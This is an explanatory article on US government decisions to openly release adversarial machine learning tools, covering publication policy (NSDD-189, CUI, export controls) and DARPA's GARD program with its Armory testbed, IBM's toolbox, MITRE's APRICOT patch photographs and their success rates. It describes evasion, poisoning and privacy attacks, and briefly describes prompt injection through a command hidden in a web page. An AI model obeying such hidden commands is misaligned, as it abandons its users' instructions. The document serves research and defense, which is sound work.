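# US government decisions to openly release adversarial machine learning tools and attack taxonomies

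## Attacks on machine learning and the US rules on publishing research

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine learning systems and of defenses against them. Machine learning systems are programs that derive their behavior from example data instead of following rules written by a programmer. They recognize objects in images, transcribe speech and answer questions, and armed forces use them too. Several organizations in or working for the US government have published test software, datasets and catalogues of attacks on such systems. The main ones are the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon; the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department; and MITRE, a nonprofit company that runs research centers for the government. Anyone, including rival governments,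 can read what they released. But DARPA keeps the attack methods of a later program, called SABER, secret.

### The main kinds of attack

A carmaker might train an image classifier to recognize road signs. The classifier's input is a photograph, represented as a list of numbers that give the color of each pixel. It combines those numbers in many stages of arithmetic to compute a score for each kind of sign, such as stop, yield or speed limit, and its answer is the sign with the highest score. Training automatically adjusts the arithmetic until the answers are right on a large set of labeled photographs, but it does not guarantee the right answer on every other photograph. An attacker can therefore start with a photograph of a stop sign and look for a change to the pixels that is too small for a person to notice but pushes the score for "speed limit" above the score for "stop". The altered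 photograph is called an adversarial input. In the usual notation, the attacker starts from an image x and looks for a change δ, no larger than a limit ε, such that the classifier's answer for x + δ differs from its answer for x.

This is an evasion attack, which alters an input to a deployed model so that the model gets it wrong. The alteration can also be physical. NIST gave two examples when it announced its classification of attacks in January 2024. Markings on a stop sign can make a car's software read it as a speed limit sign, and confusing lane lines can make the car veer off the road. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that someone places in a scene for this purpose.

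In a poisoning attack, which comes earlier, the attacker corrupts the training data, or the model itself during development, so that the finished system misbehaves. Alina Oprea of Northeastern University, a co-author of the NIST classification, said that controlling a few dozen training examples, a very small share of the whole, can be enough. In a privacy attack, the attacker queries a deployed model to learn about the model or the data behind it. This can also help an attacker make the model misbehave, since someone who has reconstructed a model from its answers can search the copy for weak spots.

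Prompt injection is an attack on language models, the programs behind chatbots. The attacker writes text that makes the model depart from its instructions, and either gives it to the model directly or puts it in material the model reads. For example, an assistant asked to summarize a web page might follow a command hidden in the page instead of summarizing it.

Researchers also sort attacks by how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including all its parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), the solicitation that opened the agency's main program on the subject, added a harder case, in which the attacker knows little about the target and cannot query it. Such "transfer" attacks are possible because an input that one model misclassifies will often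 mislead another model built for a similar task. DARPA thought them important for the future because they get around any defense that relies only on hiding the model. Keeping a military classifier secret therefore makes an attacker's work harder, but does not by itself protect the classifier from published methods.

Developers can use attack code to test their own systems, and opponents can use it to attack someone else's. A developer has to attack a system to learn whether it withstands evasion, and good public code helps the developer avoid testing against weak attacks and wrongly concluding that the system is secure. An opponent can run the same code against a similar model to find inputs that fool it, then use those inputs on the real target.

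Weak defenses make the dilemma harder. In 2019 DARPA described the field as an arms race in which researchers increasingly suspected that defending was much harder than attacking. In 2024 NIST still warned that no foolproof defense existed. An agency that publishes an attack may therefore be telling developers about a weakness they can measure but not yet fix.

### The 1985 directive

The US rules on what researchers may publish predate the problem of attacks on machine learning. The central rule is National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued to federal agencies as the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It followed Soviet and Eastern Bloc acquisition of American technology. In 1982 the Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation had sponsored a National Academy of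 Sciences study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The study found that a significant amount of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to the flow. The White House accepted the finding but cautioned that the problem could grow as government, universities and industry worked more closely together. Its public statement of September 27, 1985 (Reagan Library, 1985) also mentioned a widespread concern that efforts to keep technology from adversaries could restrain the free exchange of science.

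The directive applies to federally funded "fundamental research" at colleges, universities and laboratories. The term covers basic and applied work in science and engineering whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". It excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design, production and product use, whose results are ordinarily restricted for commercial or security reasons.

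The test therefore depends on custom, regardless of how much harm the results could do or whether they concern attack or defense. Machine learning researchers ordinarily publish their attacks, often with code, so academic work on attacks arguably fits the definition as well as any other computer science research.

The policy for research that meets the definition is that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted." Where national security requires control, the government uses classification, the formal marking of information as secret. Each agency must decide whether classification is appropriate before it makes an award and must review its awards periodically afterward, so the main decision comes before there are any results to examine.

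Under President Obama's executive order on classification, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*, an authorized official may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had it produced. The information must also belong to one of the order's listed categories, and the official must determine that its unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. An attack that a university group devised without government involvement and then posted online would fail the first condition. A finding that the same attack works on a particular American weapon could meet all of them.

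The directive bars agencies from restricting unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, treated this phrase as a loophole. It pointed out that the memorandum sent to cabinet officers with the directive stressed agencies' power to control unclassified information under existing statutes and did not mention preserving openness.

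The Pentagon restated the policy in the Department of Defense's *Contracted Fundamental Research* (2008), a memorandum supporting free scientific exchange, and again two years later in a memorandum from Ashton Carter, then an under secretary of defense. Carter called classification "the only appropriate mechanism" of control and ordered program managers to keep their research free of export controls and similar limits (Federation of American Scientists, 2010). But his exception was wider than Reagan's because it covered federal regulations and executive orders as well as statutes. An executive order alone can create a whole category of restricted information.

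### Restrictions short of classification

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is government information that is not classified but whose handling and release the government restricts under an executive order and a regulation. Contractors who hold it must secure their computers to a set standard. COGR (2025), an association of research universities, summarized the Pentagon's scheme for certifying this, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. Level 1 requires 15 basic practices for ordinary contract information. Level 2, for CUI, requires 110 security controls, and Level 3 adds more for the contracts with the highest risk. A research group therefore cannot put CUI on a public code site, and may not be able to keep it on its department's ordinary computers.

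Pre-publication review is a contractual requirement. Researchers agree to submit papers or software to the sponsor before release and, in the strict form, to publish only with permission. The requirement binds them even if the material carries no marking.

Export controls limit the transfer of certain goods, software and technical knowledge to foreign countries and foreign nationals. Explaining controlled technology to a foreign student in an American laboratory can count as an export. The regulations exclude most unclassified material that is already public, though not some encryption software. They also exclude the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. COGR (2001) traced this second exclusion to NSDD-189, although the words "export control" do not appear in the directive and the operative text is in the regulations. The exclusion depends on freedom to publish,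 so a university that gives its sponsor a veto over publication can lose the exclusion and may then need licenses for foreign members of its own team.

Export rules therefore mostly stop applying to attack software once its code is lawfully on a public website, no matter who downloads it.

### From policy to contract terms

DARPA put these rules into the GARD solicitation, which invited universities, companies and others to bid for the work. The agency quoted NSDD-189's definition of fundamental research and expected that bidders could meet the program's goals through such research. It did "not anticipate applying publication restrictions of any kind" to awards for fundamental research.

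Bidders had to indicate whether they believed their work was fundamental and explain what results they intended. DARPA could choose a proposal that fell outside the definition of fundamental research. It would then either work with the bidder to bring the plan within it or require the bidder to accept restrictions to receive the award. A main contractor could do restricted work while a subcontractor, such as a university, did fundamental research on the same project, provided the main contractor explained why the subcontractor's part qualified.

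If DARPA determined that the research was highly likely to disclose the performance of military systems, or manufacturing technologies unique and critical to defense, the award would require the researchers to get DARPA's permission before publishing anything about the program. The CUI clauses appeared in every contract. They did not apply to fundamental research, but would take effect if the nature of the work changed.

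Under these terms, secrecy depends mainly on the target of the attack. Publishing an evasion attack on a public collection of photographs discloses nothing about how an American weapon performs, even if the method might be useful to an enemy, but publishing the same attack on a fielded drone's software would disclose a good deal. DARPA could therefore run GARD as fundamental research and keep SABER's methods secret under the same policy.

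### Whether the default still holds

DARPA's *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-Wide* (2025), a solicitation from the office that ran GARD, still contains the same policy sentence and 1985 definition. For one research area, secure software, DARPA added that it provides techniques and tools as open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026), dated June 22, 2026, repeats the policy and the definition for another office.

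The newer terms give DARPA more control. In 2019 it reserved "sole discretion" over the type of award and its conditions. In both recent solicitations it also reserved sole discretion to determine whether research counts as fundamental. Their passages on fundamental research also omit the GARD expectation that no publication restrictions would apply. This omission may mean little, because an office-wide call covers many subjects and also invites classified proposals, while GARD was a single program with a known topic.

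The 2026 solicitation keeps the old default but adds security conditions. Proposals containing CUI may be stored only on systems that meet Level 2 of the certification scheme, and anyone seeking a procurement contract must meet Level 1 when they submit their proposal. For grants and similar agreements in fundamental research, DARPA assesses senior staff for signs of undue foreign influence.

Department-wide policy is similar. In guidance cleared for release in August 2025, the Department of Defense reaffirmed NSDD-189 and advised officials to avoid publication reviews and export-control limits on fundamental research unless a law or regulation explicitly required them, COGR reported. The guidance presumes that basic research (budget category 6.1) is fundamental, but presumes the same of applied research (6.2) only on university campuses. A company that builds attack software with applied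 research money does not get this presumption, so its freedom to publish depends on the terms of its contract. COGR welcomed the guidance partly because new rules on cybersecurity and CUI could otherwise make it harder to distinguish fundamental from controlled work.

Since then the department, now called the Department of War, has concentrated on the people and institutions it funds, partly under pressure from Congress. A House committee counted roughly 1,400 publications between June 2023 and June 2025 that had Pentagon funding and acknowledged collaboration with Chinese organizations. Over 700 of them involved China's defense research establishment, though COGR noted concerns about the accuracy of the data. In January 2026 Under Secretary Emil Michael announced new measures against foreign influence and intellectual property theft in the department's *The War Department Strengthens Measures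 to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. Later that year the department ordered certain universities to audit their foreign collaborations, and their exposure of sensitive or export-controlled research, by August 31.

The detailed rules are in the Department of War's *Decision Matrix to Inform Fundamental Research Proposal Mitigation Decisions* (2026). The department still defines fundamental research by reference to NSDD-189. It bars funding for researchers who take part in certain foreign talent programs, and for fundamental research done with prohibited organizations, which are named in a long set of lists. If a researcher has a past co-author at a listed institution, the proposal needs some measure to reduce the risk, but that alone is not a reason to reject it. The criteria concern affiliations, funding, patents and partners, and none covers what the researchers plan to publish.

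In August 2026 the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) described American research as a system that "remains open", while promising automated vetting of proposals and, where appropriate, continuous monitoring of funded projects. Open publication is therefore still the default in 2026, with much closer checks on who takes part. Those checks can keep a listed laboratory from getting unfinished work, know-how and money, but not from downloading a finished tool.

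NSDD-189 also only partly explains the release of attack tools. It limits when agencies can stop researchers from publishing, but it does not require an agency to fund a library of working attacks and have a contractor maintain it in a form other organizations can use, as DARPA did when it listed the deliverables for GARD.

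## Why DARPA built the GARD program to publish

DARPA decided to make GARD open before the research began. Its February 2019 solicitation set out how freely researchers could publish, which attacks they could use and what should happen to the software, nearly three years before DARPA released the results. Most of the public arguments for openness came later, from a program manager who had not founded the program.

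### Origins and participants

The plan was public by January 2019, when Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019) described a program to create models that could withstand a wide range of attacks. DARPA officially announced the program in *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on February 6, the day it met prospective bidders, and issued the solicitation six days later. DARPA planned 48 months of work in three phases and told bidders to assume a start on December 1, 2019.

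Hava Siegelmann, the first program manager, presented GARD as a correction to a field that she said had "rushed ahead, paying little attention to vulnerabilities" in machine learning (The Sociable, *‘We paid little attention to vulnerabilities in machine learning platforms’*, 2019). Bruce Draper, a computer vision researcher from Colorado State University, then ran the program. He gave his fullest account of it in *How to secure AI systems* (2023), a podcast from the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that promotes open-source software. He said he took over shortly before work started because the manager who had set up the project had to leave DARPA unexpectedly. Draper is the main public source on why DARPA released the results, but he probably did not write the terms he inherited.

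GARD had two parts. One group of teams would study why models are vulnerable and build defenses. A separate team would build a testbed, software that runs chosen attacks against chosen defenses under fixed conditions so that researchers can compare results. DARPA wanted objective tests, so no organization could win work on both parts. A government evaluator would design the test scenarios.

Draper said the program had about 15 partners, with universities developing most of the defensive algorithms and organizations such as IBM, MITRE and the contractor Two Six Technologies doing most of the testing. DARPA's web page for the program, *GARD*, credits the released tools and data to those three organizations, along with the University of Chicago and Google Research. Intel worked with Georgia Tech on object detection in the first phase. Foreign organizations could take part if they complied with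 export controls and security rules, and IBM's contributors included a team in Ireland. Draper expected DARPA's funding to end in 2024.

### Only published attacks

DARPA wrote that GARD would "rely exclusively on published attacks", including any that appeared during the program's four years. Inventing new attacks to advance the research was out of scope.

The rule matters because the security risk of releasing a tool depends on its marginal uplift, which is how much it adds to what attackers can already do with public information. Once a paper has described an attack, a rival's engineers can write their own code for it. A tested copy in a public library saves them that work and makes the attack available to people who could not have written the code, but it gives a capable state no new method. If a GARD team had invented an attack and published it, the release would have given attackers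 the method itself.

DARPA left itself several ways around the rule. The testbed team was to add new attacks as other researchers published them, "adapting them as necessary" to the program's scenarios. For example, the team might make a digital attack work in the physical world, or against a model that the attacker could only query. Most attacks at the time altered an image file already inside the computer, so turning one into a printed object that fools a camera could take real invention. DARPA also wanted the testbed to support combinations of attacks, and it planned to explore simultaneous attacks on the same system, which it acknowledged nobody had yet introduced. If the literature did not supply enough attacks for a project, the government would negotiate a change to the project's statement of work. GARD therefore probably gave attackers a small amount of help, and for a capable attacker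 most of it would have come from the adaptation of published attacks.

The government controlled the list of attacks, which it would define at the outset and revise before each round of tests. DARPA could therefore have left out an attack that seemed too dangerous to distribute, although nothing in the solicitation suggests that it meant to use the list this way.

The solicitation shows what DARPA asked for, but only the papers GARD funded can show whether researchers kept to the ban. A defense researcher could break it unintentionally, because a natural way to test a new defense is to modify a known attack until it defeats the defense. If the attack succeeds, the researcher should honestly report it, and the paper then contains an attack that no earlier paper had. DARPA did not define "novel", so whether researchers kept to the ban depends partly on whether a modified attack counts as a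 new one.

### No military targets

DARPA also ruled out attacks on military or other government systems, and any extension of the work to military datasets. It explained that GARD was basic research on machine learning methods "under general adversarial assumptions." The test scenarios would not emulate any particular system the armed forces used, and the program did not focus on sensors specific to the Defense Department. DARPA would not accept classified proposals.

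GARD's results would therefore reveal little about how American weapons perform, and its researchers could easily avoid work that needed DARPA's permission to publish.

This exclusion still leaves some risk, because a rival could practice on a public model and hope that the attack transfers to a military one. But the exclusion means the rival would have to guess how well the attack would work on the real target, or find out by using it.

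DARPA also excluded data theft, privacy attacks and model inversion from GARD. In model inversion, an attacker reconstructs training data from a model. The exclusion limited the research that DARPA paid for, but not everything in the software that it promoted. One of the tools it later published, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, also covers "extraction" and "inference" attacks, according to DARPA's release announcement (2021). The toolbox was an existing open-source library that GARD adopted and improved.

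These limits had other uses, and DARPA did not write that it chose any of them to make publication safe. Published attacks let every team test against the same attacks, which makes their defenses easier to compare. Public data lets universities take part without security clearances, and lets their foreign students work on the project without export licenses. DARPA may have accepted openness because it wanted the universities' expertise. Whatever the motive, the limits did make openness less risky.

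### Open source in the 2019 terms

Besides permitting publication, DARPA's solicitation required the teams working on theory to produce publishable papers, and in the second phase at least two had to offer general results to the wider research community. In the intellectual property clause, DARPA wrote that the program would emphasize open-source technology. It encouraged bidders to claim only rights consistent with that approach, and it expected the testbed in particular "to be made available as open source." Contractors would own what they wrote, but DARPA wanted at least the right to use it for government purposes. When judging proposals, it would consider whether intellectual property restrictions might hinder the government in passing the technology on to users.

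This clause shows that DARPA intended to release the testbed, and a testbed of this kind contains working attacks. It does not explain why the agency thought release was wise. It covers who will be able to use the software and on what terms, and does not address misuse.

The reasons DARPA gave in 2019 were mainly for doing the research rather than for publishing it. DARPA was concerned about the arms race with attackers, and also that most defenses worked only against particular attacks and that researchers tested them with measures that had little to do with security. The February announcement, reposted in Space Daily's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), also described attacks on AI as a growing worry for "defense and commercial communities". Two of Draper's later arguments, about civilian infrastructure and better testing, therefore go back to the program's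 first weeks. But the solicitation does not mention software crossing borders, spreading defenses before large attacks begin, or open societies. Draper made those arguments on the podcast in 2023, more than a year after the tools became public. They may describe what DARPA thought all along, but they are weaker evidence of its original motives than anything written in 2019.

### Spreading defenses early

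On the podcast, Draper described a city where a large share of the cars drive themselves. An adversary who could defeat the cars' software could cause crashes and disrupt the city without attacking a military target. He argued that DARPA's mission is to protect the country, so it has to care about privately owned systems as well as military ones. He conceded that most uses of AI in 2023, such as recommending films, were less dangerous. He thought this was one reason Silicon Valley had not done more work on defenses, which would also explain why a public agency had to pay for it.

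The argument gives DARPA a good reason to give defensive tools to carmakers, railroads and utilities. These companies are numerous, many have no contact with the Pentagon, and they could not all use a classified library. The argument does less to justify giving everyone the attacks. Developers need them for testing, but DARPA could have published the defenses and supplied the attack code only to companies that registered for it. Draper did not discuss this option. Because the attacks were already in the literature, requiring registration would have done little to stop a foreign intelligence service, though it might have kept a convenient version from less skilled attackers.

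Draper also wanted to move quickly. He said engineers had networked the world's computers before they thought about malicious users, and defenders have been catching up ever since. AI was not yet as widespread, so there was still time to distribute defenses "before large scale attacks start happening." Small attacks had already begun, and he mentioned a commercial malware detector that attackers had learned to fool.

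This works only if there are defenses worth distributing. In 2019 DARPA singled out one promising method, which trains a model on altered inputs so that it learns to resist them. It protected against any attack that made small changes of a particular kind, but it was slow to train and attackers could get past it with other kinds of change. In 2023 Draper called the contest between attack and defense a game of cat and mouse and doubted that any one defense would be "perfect forever."

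Draper had a more modest version of the argument, which does not require the defenses of 2021 to last. If developers all built their systems around the same toolbox, anyone who devised a better defense could pass it quickly to everyone else, much as a software company sends out a security update. Early release would then spread a common way of installing defenses. The value of that common method depends on someone maintaining the toolbox after DARPA stops paying, on other people continuing to invent defenses, and on users installing them. Draper observed that attackers in ordinary cybersecurity go after old systems that lack the latest protection.

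Draper argued that DARPA had to make the tools available "for everyone" because companies in different countries buy software from one another. He asked what good it would do for American software to be safe if the Canadian software joined to it had holes. This reasoning would justify releasing the tools to allies and trading partners that share software with the United States, but a public website also makes them available to countries whose military software the United States might one day want to defeat.

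The better GARD's defenses work, the more they help American carmakers, but also the more they help a rival protect its own target-recognition systems against counter-AI, meaning military or intelligence methods for defeating an opponent's AI. Draper described the benefit but left out the risk. Which is larger depends on how much each side relies on AI, and on whether the United States has more to gain from protecting its own systems or from attacking other people's. Draper's picture of a society full of self-driving cars and automated trains suggests that the United States has more to gain from protection, but he did not make the comparison.

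### Testing in public

When DARPA announced the release on December 21, 2021, Draper gave a different reason. He said researchers in fields such as cryptography had found that technology improves "if you are open to letting people take a run at things". He said GARD would follow their example and build a community that exchanged tools for testing defenses.

DARPA reported that researchers often believed a defense would work against a whole range of attacks, then discovered that a minor change defeated it. People who design a defense tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind, while outsiders try other attacks and have no stake in the defense surviving. GARD's 2019 rule that no organization could both build defenses and run the testbed already reflected this idea. Publishing the testbed extended independent testing to people DARPA had neither chosen nor paid. DARPA also released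 a set of deliberately broken defenses for researchers to practice on, which would make little sense if its only aim were to distribute working ones.

This argument depends less on good defenses than any of Draper's others. Showing that every available defense fails is still important to a carmaker, who can respond by delaying the product, limiting what it does or keeping a human driver. On the podcast, Draper applied the argument to government. He said that making a system more robust usually makes it less accurate, and that nobody can write a sensible policy without knowing the size of both changes. He thought insurance companies might want the same measurements, since they could have to pay when a vulnerable car crashed.

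The comparison with cryptography is weaker than it looks. Draper said that cryptographers can relate the length of a key to the security it provides, but that researchers on attacks against machine learning had nothing equivalent, and practice was ahead of theory. When a cipher fails a public test, its designers may be able to replace it with one whose strength they understand better, whereas the owner of a failed classifier may have no better one to use, and the attacker has seen the result too. Public testing therefore reliably reveals weaknesses, but it improves the technology only if somebody can repair them. It can still be the right practice, because the alternative is to rely on defenses that a rival may already know how to break.

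The armed forces also have a direct interest in public testing, apart from civilian safety, because they buy commercial AI. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, for which Draper gave an interview in January 2022, put this reason first. The military can't trust the systems it buys, or even those it builds itself, unless someone defends them. "How do you vet that", Draper asked about commercial AI, and he said that the goal was tools that would make all systems safe. He wanted the knowledge to reach developers in the military, the rest of the government and private companies. A contractor that has tested its product with public tools can sell the Air Force a sturdier product, and the Air Force can repeat the tests.

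The magazine added that a related program would "address the military more specifically." It did not name the program, and the interview does not link it to SABER or indicate whether it would publish anything. The remark suggests that DARPA did not expect GARD alone to meet military needs, which fits the exclusion of military systems and data from GARD's scope. With separate work planned for the military, DARPA had less reason to restrict GARD.

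### Open societies

Draper's broadest argument was political. One of the podcast's hosts asked whether growing friction between countries had affected his work. Draper answered that an open society does well when individuals have power, while some other societies prefer a closed, centralized model. He said GARD used open source "to support a model that does well in the free world."

This is partly a statement of values, which evidence about attacks cannot confirm or refute. It also includes the practical claim that many independent developers will gain more from a public tool than a centralized state will. That could be true, because a small American company with no security laboratory gains more from a free testbed than a large state institute that could build one. But a government that directs its laboratories can order them all to adopt a tool, while American companies may ignore it. The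 claim therefore depends on how many independent developers use the software.

Draper gave this as his own view before he spoke for the program, and the Open Source Initiative ended the episode with a notice that the speakers' opinions were their own, not their employers'. The notice also applies to his comments there on speed and borders. His arguments in the December 2021 announcement have more official weight because DARPA itself published them.

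### No published assessment of the risks

Neither the solicitation nor Draper's public explanations contain a formal assessment of what rivals or criminals might gain from the release. Draper spoke at length about adversaries as people the tools would help stop, but he did not estimate how much a ready-made attack library would help an unskilled attacker or discuss which attacks DARPA might withhold.

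DARPA must have made some judgment, because Reagan's directive requires one before an agency funds research. The solicitation gives the outcome but not the reasoning. The agency may have weighed the risks carefully in internal papers, or it may have concluded with little debate that public attacks on public data were ordinary computer science and applied the usual policy. The scope limits fit either explanation. A program that uses only known attacks and no military data might not seem to need a long assessment, which could be why none appears in the public explanations.

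### A similar preference in 2026

DARPA has since asked for open-source software in another AI program, CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering). CLARA combines machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software reaches conclusions by logical steps that people can check. The program page, DARPA's *CLARA*, describes it as fundamental research and dates the solicitation February 10, 2026. A month later, in *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), DARPA told bidders that software and algorithms developed in the program "should be open sourced" and referred them to the solicitation for the licensing terms.

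"Should" is weaker than "must", and outside accounts differ on how strict the rule is. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* lists open-source software among the things that participants will create. Almeida (2026), in *DARPA Is Funding AI You Can Actually Prove Works*, an article for a company that helps people apply for grants, said that DARPA required the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, change and sell the code. Later in the article, he called that license only "preferred". DARPA's own answer supports the expectation of open source but does not make clear which license the agency wants.

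DARPA's CLARA program has clear military uses. The program manager's slides for bidders, *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026), class the work as basic research and list the "kill web" among its applications. A kill web is a network that links sensors, decision-makers and weapons to find and strike targets. A sample exercise in the slides includes recognizing a target, choosing a weapon and checking the rules of engagement. DARPA asked for open code from CLARA even though it expected the methods to be useful in warfare, so GARD's openness was not an exception made for defensive tools. But CLARA does not produce attacks on AI systems, so it doesn't show how DARPA would handle a new attack.

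CLARA resembles GARD in how it keeps sensitive material out. Bidders must propose an unclassified problem, and DARPA did not expect their proposals to contain controlled unclassified information. One bidder had read that another DARPA program barred Chinese citizens without permanent residence from key positions, and asked whether CLARA did too. DARPA said it did not. The agency would also allow an American collaborator who worked abroad, possibly with measures to reduce the risk.

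DARPA gave practical reasons for openness in CLARA. It had a "very strong preference" for open data because teams would share and demonstrate their results to one another in workshops and competitions, and a separate team would assemble their software into a common library. Grosof hoped that later work would build a commercial community around the methods and turn them into standards. Draper similarly wanted an international community to maintain GARD's tools once DARPA's funding ran out.

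## What the GARD release contained and what became of it

The release that DARPA announced in December 2021 consisted of the Armory testbed, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a set of photographs called APRICOT, and a collection of deliberately broken defenses from Google. All four were already public. IBM had put the toolbox online in 2018, MITRE researchers had described APRICOT in a December 2019 paper, Google's collection dated from 2020, and the contractor Two Six Technologies had developed Armory in the open from the beginning. DARPA mainly added a common website and its official backing.

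### The toolbox IBM had already built

ART is a library of ready-made code that programmers call from their own programs. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes 18 evasion attacks, nine defenses against evasion, three ways to detect altered inputs and one way to detect poisoned training data. The license lets anyone use, change and sell the code. Version 1.0.0 came out in November 2019, a month before GARD was due to start. Its attacks implemented methods that researchers had already published, so the toolbox suited DARPA's rule that GARD would use only published attacks.

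The library's main convenience is ART's common wrapper, which gives all models the same set of commands. Programmers build models in several frameworks, each with its own commands, and without a wrapper they would have to rewrite every attack for each framework. For a black-box attack, the wrapper only has to return the model's answer to an input. For a white-box attack, it must also return the gradient, a list of numbers showing how much the model's error would change if each pixel changed slightly. A developer can wrap a model once, run a dozen attacks on it, add a defense and run them all again.

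Version 1.0.0 of the toolbox included only evasion attacks. By the time of the 2021 release, the toolbox also included other kinds of attack. DARPA said GARD was adding datasets and evaluation methods to turn it into a "definitive standard". The public accounts do not distinguish the additions DARPA paid for from those IBM and others would have made anyway.

DARPA did not control the toolbox either. In July 2020, IBM moved it to LF AI & Data, the part of the Linux Foundation that hosts open-source AI projects. DARPA could have declined to fund improvements to the toolbox but could not have withdrawn the attacks it contained.

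### One evaluation in Armory

Armory, which Two Six wrote under a DARPA contract, was the main new software. It provides fixed conditions for comparing the attacks and defenses that ART supplies.

A user begins with a configuration file, a short text file that names the data, the model, the attack with its settings, and the defense. With one command, Armory then fetches the data and the model and runs the test inside a container, which is a sealed software environment with fixed versions of every program. Two laboratories using the same file can therefore expect comparable results. According to *Scenarios*, a page of Armory's documentation, every scenario ends by saving a record of its measurements. Because the attacks and defenses all follow ART's format, a user can replace the defense in the file without changing anything else.

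One of the worked cases uses RESISC45, a public collection of aerial photographs in 45 classes of scene. Armory first tests the classifier on unaltered photographs, and it gets 93% right. The first attack adds a single faint pattern to every photograph, and accuracy falls to 6%. The second places a single patch in every photograph, and accuracy falls to 23%. Armory then repeats the attacks with an existing defense, JPEG compression, as a baseline. JPEG compression shrinks image files by discarding fine detail, and may discard some of the attacker's changes too. A researcher with a new defense would substitute it for the compression and compare the results.

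The testbed grew over the program. The file listing on uithub, a site that mirrors public code, includes configurations for seven rounds of evaluation. The early rounds test image classifiers, speech recognition, speaker identification and video. Later rounds add simulated street scenes, overhead views, object tracking, and poisoning of sound recordings and object detectors. In one poisoning test, the attacker adds a picture of bullet holes to training photographs of German traffic signs so that the trained model makes errors on images that contain the mark.

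Most of the data came from existing public collections. Armory's *Dataset Licensing* lists sets of handwritten digits, small photographs, traffic signs and recorded speech, under their original licenses. Most of the attack code came from ART, but DARPA had allowed the testbed team to adapt published attacks, and the file listing has a folder of about twenty files in which Two Six did so. Several of them fit patch attacks to the simulated scenes. One file is named "cascading attack", which suggests that the team also chained attacks together, as DARPA had wanted.

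Several scenarios use overhead images, including the aerial photographs, satellite images in which a detector must find objects, and a set that pairs optical images with radar. None of this is military data, but armed forces analyze similar images.

### Photographs of printed patches

APRICOT had the strongest claim to novelty in the GARD release. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the first public dataset of printed adversarial patches in ordinary surroundings. Earlier researchers had photographed physical attacks, but in fairly controlled settings. Twenty volunteers took the APRICOT pictures with their phones in the summer of 2019, after DARPA had issued the GARD solicitation but before work was due to start. The paper's acknowledgments do not mention DARPA, so MITRE probably brought an existing dataset to the program.

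The patches attack object detectors, which draw a box around each object in an image and label it. The team made 60 patches, one for each combination of ten everyday objects, two shapes and three detectors. Each patch was meant to make one detector report something that was not there, such as an apple, a suitcase or a person. Braunegg and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a patch on the road for another car and brakes or swerves for no reason a bystander could understand. To help the patches work once printed, the team optimized each one over many simulated sizes, rotations and backgrounds.

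The printed patches were ten inches across. Each volunteer received three at random and photographed them in at least five public places, indoors and out, from different distances and angles. This produced 1,011 photographs, in which the patch typically fills about 2% of the image. MITRE used 138 for developing defenses and 873 for testing.

The team counted a success when a detector reported, with more than 30% confidence, an object that overlapped the patch. It also counted how often that object was the intended one. For comparison, it pasted the patches digitally into ordinary images. The table shows the white-box results, in which each patch was tested on the detector it was made for.

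| Detector | Intended object, pasted | Intended object, photographed | Any false object, pasted | Any false object, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

The attack is clearly harder in the physical world, but part of the gap in the table arises because the pasted patches were larger. Among Faster R-CNN patches that filled less than a tenth of the image, 7% of the pasted ones and 15% of the photographed ones produced the intended object, so printing did not visibly lower that rate. The share that produced any false object still fell by about half, from 80% to 41%, and it fell more steeply for the other two detectors.

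When a photographed patch was used against a detector it was not made for, the detector reported the intended object at most 14% of the time, and often never. It reported some false object in 15% to 39% of cases. An attacker who does not know which detector is in use can therefore cause errors fairly often but can seldom choose which object is reported. These figures may overstate the attacker's success, since all three detectors were trained on the same public image dataset.

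Braunegg and colleagues also trained a detector to find the patches, using images with artificial patches pasted in. It found 98% of the photographed patches with few false alarms. A version trained on patches of random noise did almost as well. The detector had apparently learned to notice bright, busy shapes, whether or not they were attacks. The team warned that an attacker could evade it by making patches with more natural colors and textures.

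DARPA's announcement described APRICOT as letting users "project things in 3D" to reproduce physical attacks, but the paper describes ordinary labeled photographs. DARPA may have been thinking of DAPRICOT, a related dataset in Armory. In Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, the stronger of two attacks succeeded 99% of the time, with or without the baseline defense.

Other researchers built on the photographs. *Segment and Complete* (2021) added and released outlines that mark exactly which pixels belong to each patch, where MITRE had drawn only boxes. The paper's defense needed the outlines because it finds a patch and removes it from the image.

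### Defenses made to be broken

Google contributed a self-study course in evaluating defenses, which Nicholas Carlini and Alexey Kurakin published in 2020. It consists of what DARPA called "test dummies", small programs that each defend an image classifier by a common method known to fail. Students have to work out how each defense fails. This skill was scarce. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers had by then shown that more than thirty published, peer-reviewed defenses did not work.

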